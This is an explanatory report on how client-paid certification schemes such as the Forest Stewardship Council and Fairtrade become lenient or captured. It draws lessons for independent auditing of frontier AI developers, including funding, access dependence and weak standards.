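# Lessons from the capture of voluntary certification schemes for third-party AI evaluation

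## How certification is paid for and why that can make it lenient

Certification is a statement by an outside body that a product, process or organisation meets a published standard. It appears as a label on timber, coffee or organic food, and companies often require it of their suppliers. In most schemes, the firm that wants the certificate chooses and pays the inspecting body. Inspectors therefore depend for their income on the firms they inspect, although it seems fair that the firm that gains from the label should pay for it. Researchers have studied the effects of this arrangement in farming, manufacturing and finance. The same issue now arises in artificial intelligence (AI), where companies invite outside organisations to test their models for dangerous abilities.

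### The parties and the money

Most schemes share a structure that *The Quality of Audits* (Jahn, Schramm and Spiller, 2004) describes for the food industry. A scheme owner writes the standard and owns the label. A certifier, also called a certification body, inspects firms against that standard. An accreditor checks the certifier and can suspend its right to certify. The certified firm, such as a farm, sawmill or factory, sells its goods under the label to buyers who never see the inspection. *Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) points out that the Forest Stewardship Council, the Marine Stewardship Council and Fair Trade all rely on private auditors in this way.

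The certified firm pays the certifier, and the certifier pays the accreditor. Scheme owners commonly rely on licence fees or levies from firms that use the label. Buyers, who would gain most from a strict inspection, don't choose the inspector and contribute only through the price of the goods. An audit is called client-paid when the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor. Even ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for bodies that certify management systems, describes the client's payment as a "potential threat to impartiality" (quoted in guidance to assessors from Italy's national accreditation body, ACCREDIA, 2016).

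Buyers depend most on a label when they can't check the product themselves. A laboratory can find pesticide on an apple, but no test of an egg will show how the farmer kept the hen. Jahn and colleagues call such untestable qualities "Potemkin attributes". Nobody further down the supply chain can catch a careless certifier by testing these goods. The accreditor might, but Jahn and colleagues judged accreditation to be largely a formality that did not include supervising inspectors at work. Certifiers can also miss faults that a laboratory would have found. In Germany's nitrofen scandal, the certifier did not report that organic grain was stored in a warehouse contaminated with pesticide.

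### Evaluation, audit and certification

People use these three words loosely, but the differences between them matter in AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines them for work on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

An evaluation measures or analyses a property of a model or a company, such as how much help a model gives with a cyberattack, how often it deceives its users, or how well a company's managers handle risk. An audit systematically examines records, activities and claims, and ends in a conclusion that outsiders can rely on. An auditor of a model would want to confirm, among other things, that the version under test is the version customers get. An auditor of a company would also ask about its security, the models it uses only internally, and how it decides that a model is safe enough to release.

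Certification adds to an inspection a verdict on whether the thing inspected meets a standard. AI companies can already be certified for conventional information security under schemes such as ISO 27001, but those schemes have little to do with how a model behaves. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria existed for the safety of the models themselves, so a certifier would have had no settled standard to apply.

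An assessment without a pass mark can still be lenient. *Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 comparison of nine audit regimes by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, divides any audit into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. An easy test, a small sample or a generous reading of the results will each produce a milder report.

### Routes to leniency

Leniency here means reporting fewer or milder faults than an accurate inspector would. A certifier can be lenient without taking a bribe or writing anything false.

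The most obvious pressure is fear of losing the client. A firm that dislikes its audit report can hire another auditor, and the first auditor then loses an income that might have continued indefinitely, as the American watchdog group POGO argues of accountants in *Accounting's Big Lie*. Certifiers with few clients are the most exposed, and ACCREDIA tells its assessors to look at their balance sheets. According to Stein and colleagues, auditors who want repeat business have reason to be lenient if the audited firm selects them, but reason to show quality if a public body appoints them.

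Firms can also shop for an easy certifier, even if every certifier is honest. Certifiers will differ somewhat in strictness, if only because people judge differently, and where firms choose freely, the milder ones will tend to attract more clients. Jahn and colleagues reported that suppliers in most food schemes could switch certifier even in the middle of a contract, and that nobody published the switch. A later article, *The Reliability of Certification* (Jahn, Schramm and Spiller, 2005), also noted a drift towards price wars. Price wars put thorough certifiers at a further disadvantage, because careful inspection takes more paid hours.

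Familiarity also influences inspectors, but more slowly. An inspector who has visited the same managers for years may come to trust explanations that a newcomer would question. ACCREDIA advises that one team carry out no more than three successive audits of the same organisation. However, each new team must then learn the business again. As a compromise, Jahn and colleagues suggest contracts that run for several years and end on a date fixed in advance.

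When an auditor also sells advice to a firm it audits, the firm becomes a more valuable client, and the auditor may end up inspecting arrangements it helped to design. John Coffee, a professor at Columbia Law School, told Multinational Monitor (2002) that accountants had come to treat the audit as a way to reach senior managers, who might then buy more lucrative services. The ISO standard treats consultancy by a body related to the certifier as a significant threat to impartiality. European Accreditation's *Question 33.1 Impartiality* gives the standard's recognised remedy, which is for the certifier to wait at least two years after the consultancy ends before certifying the client.

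An auditor can report every fault it finds and still leave a false impression if its contract limits the scope of the audit to exclude the areas where the faults are. Brundage and colleagues warn that narrow scopes let a company formally meet its commitments while serious risks go unexamined, and they want auditors to be free to widen an inquiry once it has begun.

An auditor that takes no fee can still be lenient because it depends on the company for access. It needs the company's permission to study an unreleased AI model or internal records, and will need it again for the next model. Brundage and colleagues think this may put implicit pressure on AI evaluators to soften or withhold their findings.

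The evidence for these routes is uneven. Harvard Business School's *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, a summary of a research review by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, lists five conditions under which studies have found monitors to be more lenient: a long relationship with the firm, a chance to sell it other services, more competition among monitors, direct payment by the firm, and weak training. Weak training involves no conflict of interest. The list does not include scope or access, and Brundage and colleagues base their case for both on reasoning about incentives rather than on measured leniency.

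### Capture of the auditor and capture of the standard

Capture occurs when a body meant to check firms drifts toward serving those firms' interests. An auditor can be captured and apply a sound standard weakly. The scheme owner can also be captured and write a weak standard, in which case even a strict auditor's certificates mean little. Jahn and colleagues assume in their model that the scheme owner wants the best possible inspections, but they concede that this may not hold in practice, for instance where farming interests outweigh those of consumers.

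Inaccurate audits and weak standards need different remedies. A second inspection will show whether the auditor reported accurately, but not whether the standard was too weak. AI evaluation has a similar problem with weak standards, because an auditor may be checking a developer against the developer's own safety policy. Brundage and colleagues observe that these policies often set the level of unacceptable risk very high and describe the effect of safeguards vaguely. An auditor could truthfully confirm that a company had followed such a policy without telling the public much about the danger.

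### When leniency pays

Jahn and colleagues adapt a cost model from financial auditing. Stricter inspection costs a certifier more work and a greater risk of losing the client. Laxer inspection brings a risk of lost reputation and legal liability. The certifier settles where the two balance. If one leaves aside the cost of the inspection work, the model reduces to a simple condition. Leniency pays when

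**(extra chance of losing the client by reporting honestly) × (value of the client) > (chance of being exposed) × (cost of exposure)**

In this example with invented numbers, a certifier expects to earn $300,000 from a client over the coming years, half of it from selling advice. An honest report would raise the chance of losing that client by 20 percentage points, an expected loss of 0.20 × $300,000, or $60,000. A lenient report has a 2% chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the certifier $2 million in lost business and damages, an expected loss of 0.02 × $2 million, or $40,000. The certifier can therefore expect to be $20,000 better off if it is lenient.

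Each main kind of reform changes a different term. A central pool pays auditors from a common fund, and if a neutral body also assigns them, the audited firm can't take its business away from them. A back-check tests an auditor by independently repeating a measurement the auditor has already made.

| Reform | Term it changes | Cost of honesty | Cost of leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $60,000 | $40,000 |
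| Neutral assignment and a central pool | Extra chance of losing the client, from 20% to 0 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Ban on selling advice to audited firms | Value of the client, from $300,000 to $150,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Back-checks | Chance of exposure, from 2% to 5% | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| Wider legal liability | Cost of exposure, from $2 million to $4 million | $60,000 | $80,000 |

Each of the four reforms is enough on its own here only because the invented numbers start close together. With a richer client or a smaller chance of exposure, one reform alone might not be enough. The condition also omits the money saved by skimping on inspection, which is a further reason for leniency, and it doesn't cover inspectors who are lenient out of fondness for a client rather than calculation. Evidence on changing who pays is thin. Brundage and colleagues cite as one of the few exceptions a randomised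 trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors reported pollution more truthfully under a package of such reforms.

Liability is weaker in practice than the table suggests. Jahn and colleagues break it into the chance of discovery, the chance that a court then holds the certifier liable, and the size of the penalty. They wrote in 2004 that in Germany and many other European countries, only the party that had signed the contract with the certifier could recover damages. That party is the certified firm, which may have wanted the leniency. American law has a comparable obstacle in *in pari delicto* ("in equal fault"), a doctrine that blocks a company from suing outside compliance advisers for negligence when the company shares the blame. In *Compliance Gatekeepers*, Eckstein and Shapira (2024) ask courts to rethink this doctrine.

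Stahl and Strausz (2017) give a theoretical reason to doubt that making buyers pay for certification is an easy solution. Buyers pay for an inspection when they are unsure of a product's quality, so a certifier that depends on their fees profits from their uncertainty and will set its price to preserve it. When sellers pay to prove quality, the certifier earns more by making quality clearer to the market. This argument is about pricing and does not remove the temptation to be lenient, but it does count in favour of letting sellers pay.

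### The case for trusting reputation

Many people in the business think the right-hand side of the condition is already large enough. An auditor sells credibility, and a scandal with one client can drive away all the others. Coffee's *Understanding Enron* calls auditors "reputational intermediaries", who pledge their good name to vouch for someone else's information. Philip Laskawy, a former global chairman of the accounting firm Ernst & Young, made a similar argument in Knowledge at Wharton's *Do High Consulting Fees Compromise the Independence of CPA Firms*. He said that large fees may look bad, but partners would generally never approve something improper to keep one, because the firm's reputation matters too much.

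Suppose exposure would destroy the auditor's whole business, and the invented 20-point risk of losing the client still applies. Under the condition, if that client brings in 1% of the business, leniency is profitable only when the chance of exposure is below 0.2%. Coffee similarly argued that an auditor once had to be irrational to risk its name for a client worth less than 1% of revenue. If the client brings in 25%, leniency is profitable whenever the chance of exposure is below 5%. Jahn and colleagues proposed 25% as the most that any one client should contribute. Benchmarks elsewhere are typically 10% or 15%, according to Brundage and colleagues, who doubt that AI auditors could stay under those figures with so few frontier developers to work for.

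A certifier can also profit from a reputation for leniency. *Two-sided reputation in certification markets* (Bouvard and Levy, 2013) models a certifier that collects its fee in advance, whatever the result, so it gains nothing directly from a favourable report. Sellers of good products want an accurate certifier, while sellers of bad products want one accurate enough for its certificate to impress buyers but not so accurate that it catches them. Because both groups pay fees, the certifier earns most with a middling reputation for accuracy, and one that buyers regard as very accurate has a reason to become less so. In the model, competition helps if each seller can hold only one certificate, since good sellers choose the more accurate certifier, but makes the problem worse if sellers can hold several.

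Bouvard and Levy quote two former Moody's executives who remember the credit-rating agency differently. One said that its track record was its "bread and butter", while the other described a deliberate push to seem "business-friendly". Both could be right, since the paper's model predicts both motives.

Reputation also matters only if people know about it and care. Organic farming experts in Germany and Britain told Jahn and colleagues that few customers or suppliers took notice of a certifier's reputation. Shoppers look for the organic label and seldom know which company did the inspection. Many people who buy kosher food, by contrast, look for a particular certifier's mark.

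## Forest certification: the Forest Stewardship Council and its auditors

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) is the non-profit that owns the certification scheme behind a widely used label for timber and paper from responsibly managed forests. Environmental groups, social organisations and some timber companies set it up in 1993, a year after governments at the United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro failed to agree a binding treaty on forests. *Certified integrity?* (Søreide and Williams, 2013) traces the origin of forest certification to that failure. The idea was that buyers who preferred responsibly produced wood would give loggers a commercial reason to protect forests.

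The FSC standard covers about 4% of the world's forest area and roughly a tenth of its wood production, according to Isman's (2023) doctoral thesis in economics, *Three essays on the economics of voluntary certification*. Unlike its main rival, the FSC publishes the results of its forest audits, so researchers can study how its auditors behave.

### Who writes the rules

The FSC's members are about 1,150 people and organisations. Each belongs to an environmental, social or economic chamber, and each chamber holds a third of the vote regardless of its size. Half of each chamber's vote goes to members from the global North and half to members from the global South. According to FSC's *Report on Result of Motions voted on at the 2017 General Assembly* (2017), a motion passes only if it wins two thirds of the total vote and a majority in every chamber.

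Each chamber therefore has a veto, so timber companies can't weaken the standard by themselves, but they can block attempts to tighten it. Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at "make or break" FSC meeting* records how the chambers used their vetoes in 2022. A motion to make wood traceable through the supply chain won 74% of the total vote but failed because 54% of the economic chamber opposed it. The environmental and social chambers blocked a proposal, backed by 73% of industry members, that would have let the FSC expel members for denigrating it.

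### From application to certificate

A company that wants an FSC certificate hires an approved certifier. The forest managers Isman surveyed paid a median fee of about $7,000 a year. The auditors interview foresters, check records and visit a sample of sites. They compare their findings with ten principles, which include obeying the law, respecting the rights of workers and indigenous peoples, and protecting valuable habitats.

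When auditors find a fault, they issue a corrective action request, which lists what the company must fix and by when. In the period Isman studied, a certifier that found five or more major faults in one audit had to suspend the certificate. If it found fewer, it had to check after three months that the company had corrected them. Auditors return every year and do a fuller audit every fifth year. Separate "chain of custody" certificates cover the sawmills, factories and traders that handle the wood afterwards.

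The certifiers answer to Assurance Services International (ASI), which the FSC set up as its accreditor in 2005. The FSC still owns ASI but handed control to a separate supervisory board in 2017. ASI's inspectors either watch a certifier at work or visit the forest afterwards and compare their findings with the certifier's report. Isman found that ASI suspended two of the seven largest certifiers between 2010 and 2020, and permanently barred one of them from Brazil.

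Auditors can use corrective action requests to force a change or to put off a difficult decision. *SmartWood's certification of the Forest Industry Organisation* (Lang, 2003) describes a Thai plantation company that had to meet fifteen conditions within a year of certification. The certifier, SmartWood, had said it would otherwise revoke the certificates. When its auditors returned in May 2002, the company had failed five of the conditions and only partly met seven more. SmartWood kept the certificates and issued new requests, many of them weaker than the original conditions, with later deadlines. Lang is a longstanding critic of the FSC, but the count of missed conditions came from SmartWood's own team.

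### What campaigners and journalists found

The Thai company was one of nine case studies in *Trading in Credibility* (Counsell and Loraas, 2002), a report from the Rainforest Foundation, a charity that works with indigenous forest peoples. The report concluded that certifiers had approved forest managers who were clearly in serious breach of the FSC's principles. It attributed this to the certifiers' commercial interest in a successful assessment and to the FSC's failure to develop workable sanctions against certifiers. Other environmental groups were hostile to the report, according to *Sting's forest lobby attacks 'green' timber trade* in The Independent. The Foundation looked for cases after hearing a growing number of complaints, so its nine studies show that bad certificates existed on several continents but not how common they were.

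Two decades later, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) and 39 media partners published a much broader investigation, "Deforestation Inc." (2023). Over nine months, 140 reporters reviewed inspection records, court filings and data on environmental violations involving companies in at least 50 countries. They found more than 340 certified companies in the forest products industry that had faced accusations of environmental crimes or other wrongdoing since 1998. About 50 of these held a sustainability certificate when a government agency fined or convicted them. The reporters also identified 48 auditing firms that had approved companies facing such accusations.

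The figure of 50 is more informative than the 340, since an accusation may be false and may come years before or after the certificate. Even a conviction doesn't prove that the auditor was lenient, because the offence may have happened outside the certified forest or the company may have hidden it well. The reporters also covered several labels and gave no error rate, which would require knowing how many certified companies they could have caught. However, the ICIJ considers its count almost certainly too low, because many government databases don't name the offender.

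Some individual cases are better evidence of leniency. In Finland, courts had fined two forestry companies for felling trees in protected areas, so the companies' auditors did not need to discover the violations themselves. The auditors still left the fines out of their reports, and both companies kept their certificates.

Auditing firms told the ICIJ that such cases were a small share of their work. Linda Brown, co-founder of the American certifier SCS Global Services, accused critics of trying to "use the exception to prove the rule". ASI said it had blocked 88 companies from holding FSC certificates over the previous five years.

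### Felling in the breeding season: the Ukraine case

In June 2020 the campaign group Earthsight alleged in *Flatpacked Forests* that the FSC had certified illegally cut wood from Ukraine's Carpathian forests that ended up in IKEA furniture (summarised in Eco-Business' *Pressure on FSC to address transparency and conflict of interest concerns*). Much of the argument was about "sanitary felling", the removal of diseased or damaged trees. Ukrainian law restricts it from April to mid-June, when animals are breeding. A certified forestry company at Velyky Bychkiv had continued felling during those months.

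The FSC replied in its *FAQ* (2020) that the company had done nothing wrong. Certifiers and ASI both read the law as banning sanitary felling only in areas that the local authority had designated, and the company had been working outside them. The FSC conceded that the law was open to interpretation and wrote to the Ukrainian authorities for clarification. A back-check would not have helped, because ASI's inspectors would have applied the same reading of the law and approved the same felling.

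In the same reply, the FSC was asked whether foresters showed auditors only their best sites. It answered that certifiers chose their own sample plots but had no common method for choosing them. The FSC also reported that ASI had watched an audit by SGS, a large Swiss certifier, at a company facing a corruption investigation. SGS's auditors had reviewed the investigation but left it out of their report, which ASI recorded as a fault.

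The FSC pointed out that it had terminated the certificates of 29 organisations in Ukraine and that a new national standard required companies to assess their corruption risks. Earthsight answered that the underlying problem was the FSC's failure to act against the certifiers that had issued the certificates. According to Isman, the FSC later asked ASI to check a certifier's performance.

Isman also made a crude estimate, based on Earthsight's findings, that one certified Ukrainian enterprise could have gained around $100,000 from illegal logging that its certifier did not detect. That is about 14 times the median audit fee.

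### How much auditors differ

Scandals can't show whether leniency is routine, so Isman collected public audit reports from 2015 to 2019 in regions that together hold a third of all FSC certificates. Three quarters of the 3,810 audits reported no major violation, and only 2% reported five or more.

Comparing the certifiers' raw averages would be misleading, because badly run forests may seek out lenient certifiers, which could then report more faults than strict certifiers working in well-run forests. Isman therefore adjusted for many characteristics of the forest, the country and the audit, and used a statistical correction for differences the data did not record. All else being equal, the most lenient certifier reported only about a third as many major violations as the strictest.

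Forest managers seem to know which certifiers are lenient and to prefer them. Isman estimated from their choices that they would pay over $4,000 more, about 40% of the average fee, for a certifier that was more lenient by one standard deviation, a typical gap between certifiers. But managers changed certifier in only 3% of their yearly decisions. They appeared to value staying with their current certifier about as much as they valued leniency, which limits how much they shop around.

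Auditors also reported about twice as many major violations when ASI inspected their audits, which it did for only 3% of audits. Even after Isman's adjustments, some of that increase may come from ASI choosing forests where it expected trouble. If most of it comes from auditors knowing that ASI is involved, ordinary audits leave out about half of the major violations that the same auditors would report if ASI were inspecting.

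These estimates rank certifiers against one another. Isman had no independent count of the violations in each forest, so even the strictest certifier may miss many. FTA's *Scientists urge revision of sustainable forest product certification indicators* describes a study by researchers in Brazil, who found that auditors there failed to guarantee that certified companies fully met the labour and environmental requirements. The researchers blamed poor transparency and unclear indicators.

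### What happens to the forests

Whether certification protects forests is a separate question from whether auditors are lenient. To study the effect of certification, researchers find certified and uncertified forests that were similar beforehand and compare how they change. Comparing forests without matching them this way would not isolate the effect, because forests that were already well run may be more likely to be certified.

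Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015) used data on villages in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, and estimated that FSC certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008. Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018) followed individual forests in Mexico and reported no statistically significant effect on deforestation. The Mexican result is more typical. Isman lists four studies of this kind that found no significant effect on forests and two, including the Indonesian one, that found one.

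A null result for tree cover is weak evidence of lenient auditing, however. Satellites can easily measure loss of tree cover, but much of the FSC standard concerns other things. In 35 Mexican forests whose audit summaries covered 2000 to 2013, most violations were social, economic or legal, according to research that Isman cites. Isman also read a random sample of 20 audits with major violations. Most corrections were cheap, such as buying missing protective clothing for loggers, and very few required a company to cut less wood. Auditors who strictly enforced rules like these could make logging safer without reducing the loss of tree cover.

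A lenient audit can also do some good. When a certifier reports only a third of the problems its strictest rival would report, the company must still correct those problems to keep its certificate. The standard can therefore improve the average certified forest while lenient auditors let some badly run forests keep the label. Grant Rosoman of Greenpeace International, which left the FSC in 2018, told Eco-Business that the FSC was the best certification system for sustainable wood, and that its "bad eggs" were undermining it.

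### PEFC and the cost of being strict

A company that finds the FSC too demanding can use the main alternative, the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), which recognises a wide range of national standards. According to the ICIJ, environmental groups and forestry experts have often described PEFC as less rigorous and closer to industry. PEFC disputes this, saying that small and family forest owners founded it and that industry is only one of nine groups that set its standards.

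Competition from easier labels limits how strict the FSC can be. In 2002 Counsell and Loraas warned that the FSC could not win a "game of quantities" against them, and that chasing growth had led it to certify forests that did not qualify. The FSC also cited this competition to defend staying in Ukraine, where it said there were "only weaker alternatives".

In 2014, the FSC toughened its standard by requiring certified companies to preserve at least 80% of any large, undisturbed forest on their land. Isman and co-authors found that, after the change, Russian logging concessions containing such forest became less likely to gain or keep certification than concessions without any. They also found signs that more undisturbed forest survived where companies remained certified, though tree loss inside those areas did not measurably fall.

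Stricter auditing would involve the same trade-off. Isman simulated what would happen if ASI suspended the most lenient certifier. Almost 6% fewer forests would take part, but the remaining audits would find and correct enough extra violations to raise quality by 2.5% across all the forests, including those that dropped out. Isman also simulated raising the minimum level of strictness and found that quality improved for increases of up to about 250%. The strictest certifier reports about three times as much as the most lenient, so on this estimate the FSC could bring every certifier close to the strictest one's level and still improve overall quality. Isman measures quality by the violations that certifiers report, and does not distinguish between a company that moves to PEFC and one that gives up certification.

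### The proposal to pay the FSC instead

In 2002, Counsell and Loraas proposed that forest companies stop hiring their own certifiers. A company would instead apply to the FSC's secretariat and pay it the fee. The secretariat would appoint the assessors, subject to approval by a national working group, and would itself decide whether to grant the certificate. Independent evaluators would check a sample of its decisions every year.

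Simon Counsell, a founding member of the FSC, later suggested a version that kept the certifiers. In WRM's *The rot at the core of the FSC apple*, he proposed that companies sign contracts with the FSC, which would put each audit out to tender. Certifiers would compete on the quality and price of their inspections, and the FSC could withhold payment for poor work. He claimed that some of the largest certifiers had threatened to leave when the FSC tried to apply its rules strictly. Neither version would have assigned auditors at random, which a trial in Gujarat later did.

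Both versions would also have made the FSC dependent on certification fees. The FSC might then have favoured lenient assessors itself if it wanted to expand the use of its label. Counsell and Loraas acknowledged that their model would need careful safeguards, and the annual check on a sample of certificates was meant to address this risk.

The idea reached the FSC's General Assembly in 2017 as Motion 61. The Rainforest Alliance, itself a certifier, opposed the original wording. Presenting its case in *Can CBs deliver independent audits?*, Coe (2017) argued that taking away a company's choice of certifier would go against the spirit of a voluntary scheme, that small certifiers might not survive without predictable business, and that auditors who knew a company well could work more efficiently. Existing rules already made certifiers rotate their auditors, and Coe thought that standard report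 templates and minimum numbers of auditor days might achieve much of the rest.

Members then amended the motion, reducing it to a request for an independent review of the auditing system and possible solutions. It passed with 83% of the vote, including 65% of the economic chamber. By 2020 the FSC was calling payment by clients an "inherent conflict of interest", but it said nobody had offered a demonstrably viable alternative except small local schemes that could not work globally.

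According to Earthsight, members saw the resulting study at a virtual meeting in 2021. The study acknowledged that the payment arrangement threatened the integrity of the system, and recommended more research into how widespread the problem was. The FSC said that its main worries about reform were higher costs and poor uptake, and the discussion ended without a decision. The worry about uptake fits Isman's evidence that some companies would leave if audits became stricter, but that evidence also suggests that the FSC could withstand losing some of them.

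The palm oil industry's certification scheme, the RSPO, voted more directly on the same question. Its members rejected, by 126 votes to 101, a motion to develop procedures for separating auditors from the companies they audit (RSPO, *Delinking Auditors from the operations they audit*).

### The rules for certifiers in 2025 and 2026

Companies still choose and pay their certifiers, but the rules for certifiers have changed. FSC's *General Requirements for Certification Bodies* (2025) took effect on 1 October 2025, with a transition period until 31 March 2027. All certifiers must now comply with ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products and processes.

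Under the main changes described in FSC's *Public consultation on the general requirements for certification bodies and related procedures* (2025), anyone who has worked as a consultant for a company must wait at least three years before auditing it or deciding on its certificate, a year longer than the usual wait under the ISO standard for management systems. Companies must also deal with faults sooner, correcting even a minor fault before the certifier decides whether to grant or maintain the certificate, although they have until the next annual audit to fix its cause.

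Certifiers and companies disliked the draft rules on faults. Some objected that PEFC and other schemes allowed more time for minor faults. Others predicted that auditors would record minor faults as "observations", which don't threaten the certificate. If they are right, milder reporting will partly offset the tougher penalty. The FSC adjusted the deadlines and said it had kept the changes as small as the ISO standard allowed.

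European Union law on accreditation is changing how certifiers are overseen. FSC (2023) describes a new system with two tiers of checks. National accreditation bodies are to check certifiers based in the European Economic Area and the UK against the ISO standard, while ASI's North American branch checks the rest. ASI's office in Bonn carries out the FSC-specific checks on all certifiers. ASI has signed agreements with the national bodies of Germany, Italy and the UK and is to transfer certifiers to them once reviews of the certification schemes are complete.

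In 2020 the FSC had presented its single worldwide accreditor as an advantage over schemes that relied on national bodies, saying it made the checks consistent. When someone asked during the consultation how the national bodies would apply FSC rules consistently, the FSC answered that this was outside the scope of the revision. Members are also uneasy about ASI itself. In a motion proposed for the 2025 General Assembly (FSC, 2025), they asked for better-qualified auditors and closer oversight by ASI, and complained that the FSC had little influence over how ASI works.

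ASI has continued to suspend certifiers. The *FSC®* page of RINA, an Italian certifier, says that ASI suspended RINA's chain-of-custody accreditation worldwide for six months from 19 December 2024 because external auditors in China had broken FSC requirements.

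## Fair trade labels: when the standard-setter depends on the brands

Fair trade labels indicate that farmers or farm workers in poorer countries got better terms than they would have got on the ordinary market. The best-known label belongs to Fairtrade International, a non-profit based in Bonn. Its standards set a minimum price for many crops and add a premium, an extra payment that farmers or workers can spend on shared projects. A long-running complaint about fair trade is that the label's owners weakened the standard to suit large buyers, whereas most critics of the Forest Stewardship Council complained that auditors failed to apply its standard.

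### Who pays whom

Producers and traders pay FLOCERT, the company that audits them for Fairtrade International. According to FLOCERT's *Fairtrade Certification Fees* (2026), a single farmers' co-operative pays €612 to apply and then a basic fee of €1,629 to €3,113 a year, depending on how many members it has. The yearly fee is due whether or not FLOCERT has carried out an audit or reached a decision. Traders in the lower of two fee bands generally move to the higher one if their last audit found more than two major faults, which raises the standard base fee from €2,310 to €3,338. FLOCERT therefore has a small financial reason to report faults, but it loses the whole fee if a customer leaves.

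A brand that puts the Fairtrade mark on its packaging signs a contract with a national Fairtrade organisation and pays a separate licence fee based on sales volume, as Fairtrade Canada's *Understanding license fees* explains. In January 2024, Fairtrade Finland (2024) charged 2.1% of wholesale value for most products. At that rate, a brand with €10 million of labelled sales would pay €210,000 a year, about as much as 94 mid-sized co-operatives pay FLOCERT in basic fees. In Britain, the Fairtrade Foundation offers discounts for higher sales.

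The national organisations pass on a percentage of their licence income to Fairtrade International. These payments made up 80% of its €34.4 million income in 2025, according to its annual report, *Fairness first*. The body that writes the standard therefore earns more when brands sell more labelled goods. The three regional producer networks that speak for farmers also earn more, because they receive 44% of Fairtrade International's spending.

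Brands have no reserved seats on its board. Of the ten members in March 2026, three represented producers, four represented the national organisations and three were independent. In the FSC, by contrast, companies vote on the rules and can block changes. A brand's main power over Fairtrade is that it can leave, and some brands are large enough for this to matter. Starbucks alone sold a fifth of all Fairtrade coffee in the United States in 2010, according to the Center for Global Development's *Is My Fair Trade Coffee Really Fair?*

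A scheme can survive the loss of large buyers, however. Sainsbury's, Mondelez and Tesco indicated that they would move away from Fairtrade in 2017, but a market report quoted in the Scottish Government's *Fair Trade in Scotland* found that Fairtrade sales grew by 2.5% in volume and 7% in value over the year it covered.

### Jaffee's argument

The sociologist Daniel Jaffee has made the most detailed case that large buyers captured the standard. *Weak Coffee* (Jaffee 2012) argues that companies co-opt a movement built on labels mainly by diluting its standards. *Corporate Cooptation of Organic and Fair Trade Standards* (Jaffee and Howard 2010) had already described companies in the organic and fair trade movements trying to defuse threats to their profits and their usual ways of producing and trading.

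One of the clearest examples is the minimum purchase rule for fair trade coffee. Transfair USA (later renamed Fair Trade USA), which owned the American label, at first required companies to buy at least 5% of their supply of a crop on fair trade terms. *Who's the Fairest of Them All?* (Jaffee and Howard, 2016) recounts that it dropped the rule by 2000, when Starbucks joined while buying less than 1% of its coffee on those terms. Small firms accused the newcomers of free-riding on the label. Stricter auditing would not have helped these firms, because a company buying 1% now complied with the rules.

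Jaffee and Howard also point to how Transfair USA was run. Its European counterparts grew out of social movements, and most of those movements kept a say in the certifiers' decisions. Social movements had little say in Transfair USA almost from the start, and its chief executive held considerable power. By 2011, nearly all the small and medium-sized companies committed to the movement had left, which removed many of the licensees most likely to oppose further concessions.

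Inflation can also weaken a standard without anyone rewriting it. The minimum coffee price was set at $1.26 a pound in 1988 and did not rise automatically with inflation or farmers' costs. Fairtrade raised it several times, but never by enough to restore its original value. Jaffee and Howard calculated that it would have had to reach $2.70 by 2014 to be worth as much to producers as it was in 1988.

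The evidence for capture is mostly circumstantial. The 5% rule disappeared as Starbucks, a very large buyer, arrived, and the fee structure gave Transfair USA a reason to want its business. But an organisation that cared only about farmers might also have let Starbucks start small in the hope that it would buy more later. Worldwide fair trade sales grew from less than $1 billion in 2001 to over $7 billion about a decade later. *Where now fair trade* (Doherty 2013) describes strong evidence that this success came from fair trade's market orientation, but it also reports that many authors warn that dealing uncritically with big business risks diluting the movement.

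### The 2011 split over coffee estates

The international rules let large estates sell certified tea and bananas, but only small farmers' organisations could sell certified coffee. On 15 September 2011, Fair Trade USA and Fairtrade International announced that Fair Trade USA would leave the international network at the end of the year. In their joint statement, reproduced in Fair Jewelry Action's *Fair Trade USA Leaves The International FLO Network*, they said they shared a mission but had "different perspectives on how best to achieve" it.

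Fair Trade USA argued that the rules were inconsistent and excluded many of the people who most needed help. It planned to certify coffee estates and small farmers who did not belong to a co-operative. Its chief executive, Paul Rice, called hired farm workers "the poorest of the poor". Supermarket News reported that Fair Trade USA wanted to double American sales for fair trade farmers by 2015.

Small farmers feared that buyers would switch to estates. Their co-operatives were already short of customers, selling only 31% of their harvests on fair trade terms in 2011, according to Fairtrade International figures cited by Jaffee and Howard. World Tea News' *Fair Trade USA Splits with FLO* reported that the producer networks were also angry that nobody had consulted them. Merling Preza, president of one coffee producers' group, accepted that estate workers' rights needed defending but said this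 was a job for governments and the International Labour Organization. Even IATP, the farm-policy institute that had founded Fair Trade USA, strongly disagreed with the decision to leave.

After the split, Fair Trade USA allowed estates to certify any crop. It kept Fairtrade International's minimum prices, but its rules for hired labour were the most general and least rigorous of those Jaffee and Howard compared. At an estate certified by Fairtrade International, workers held a majority on the committee that spent the premium, and managers could not vote. Fair Trade USA required only that the committee include both workers and managers. In 2014 Fairtrade International began to require progress towards a living wage, while Fair Trade USA had no binding rule on living wages.

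Most of the largest companies, including Starbucks, Green Mountain Coffee and Dole, stayed with Fair Trade USA. The Nation's *The Brawl Over Fair Trade Coffee* describes how Equal Exchange, a long-established fair trade coffee company, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement urging Green Mountain to withdraw its support. In 2012 Fairtrade International launched its own American label, Fairtrade America, and Latin American producers introduced another, the Small Producer Symbol. A Swiss organic certifier had offered a fourth label, Fair for Life, since 2006.

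| Label, as of the mid-2010s | Crops grown on estates | Minimum share a company must buy | Small producers' role in running it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Trade USA | All allowed | None | None |
| Fairtrade America | Some allowed, but not coffee or cocoa | None | Half of the assembly and 36% of the board |
| Fair for Life | All allowed | Yes | None |
| Small Producer Symbol | None allowed | 5%, rising to 25% | They own the label |

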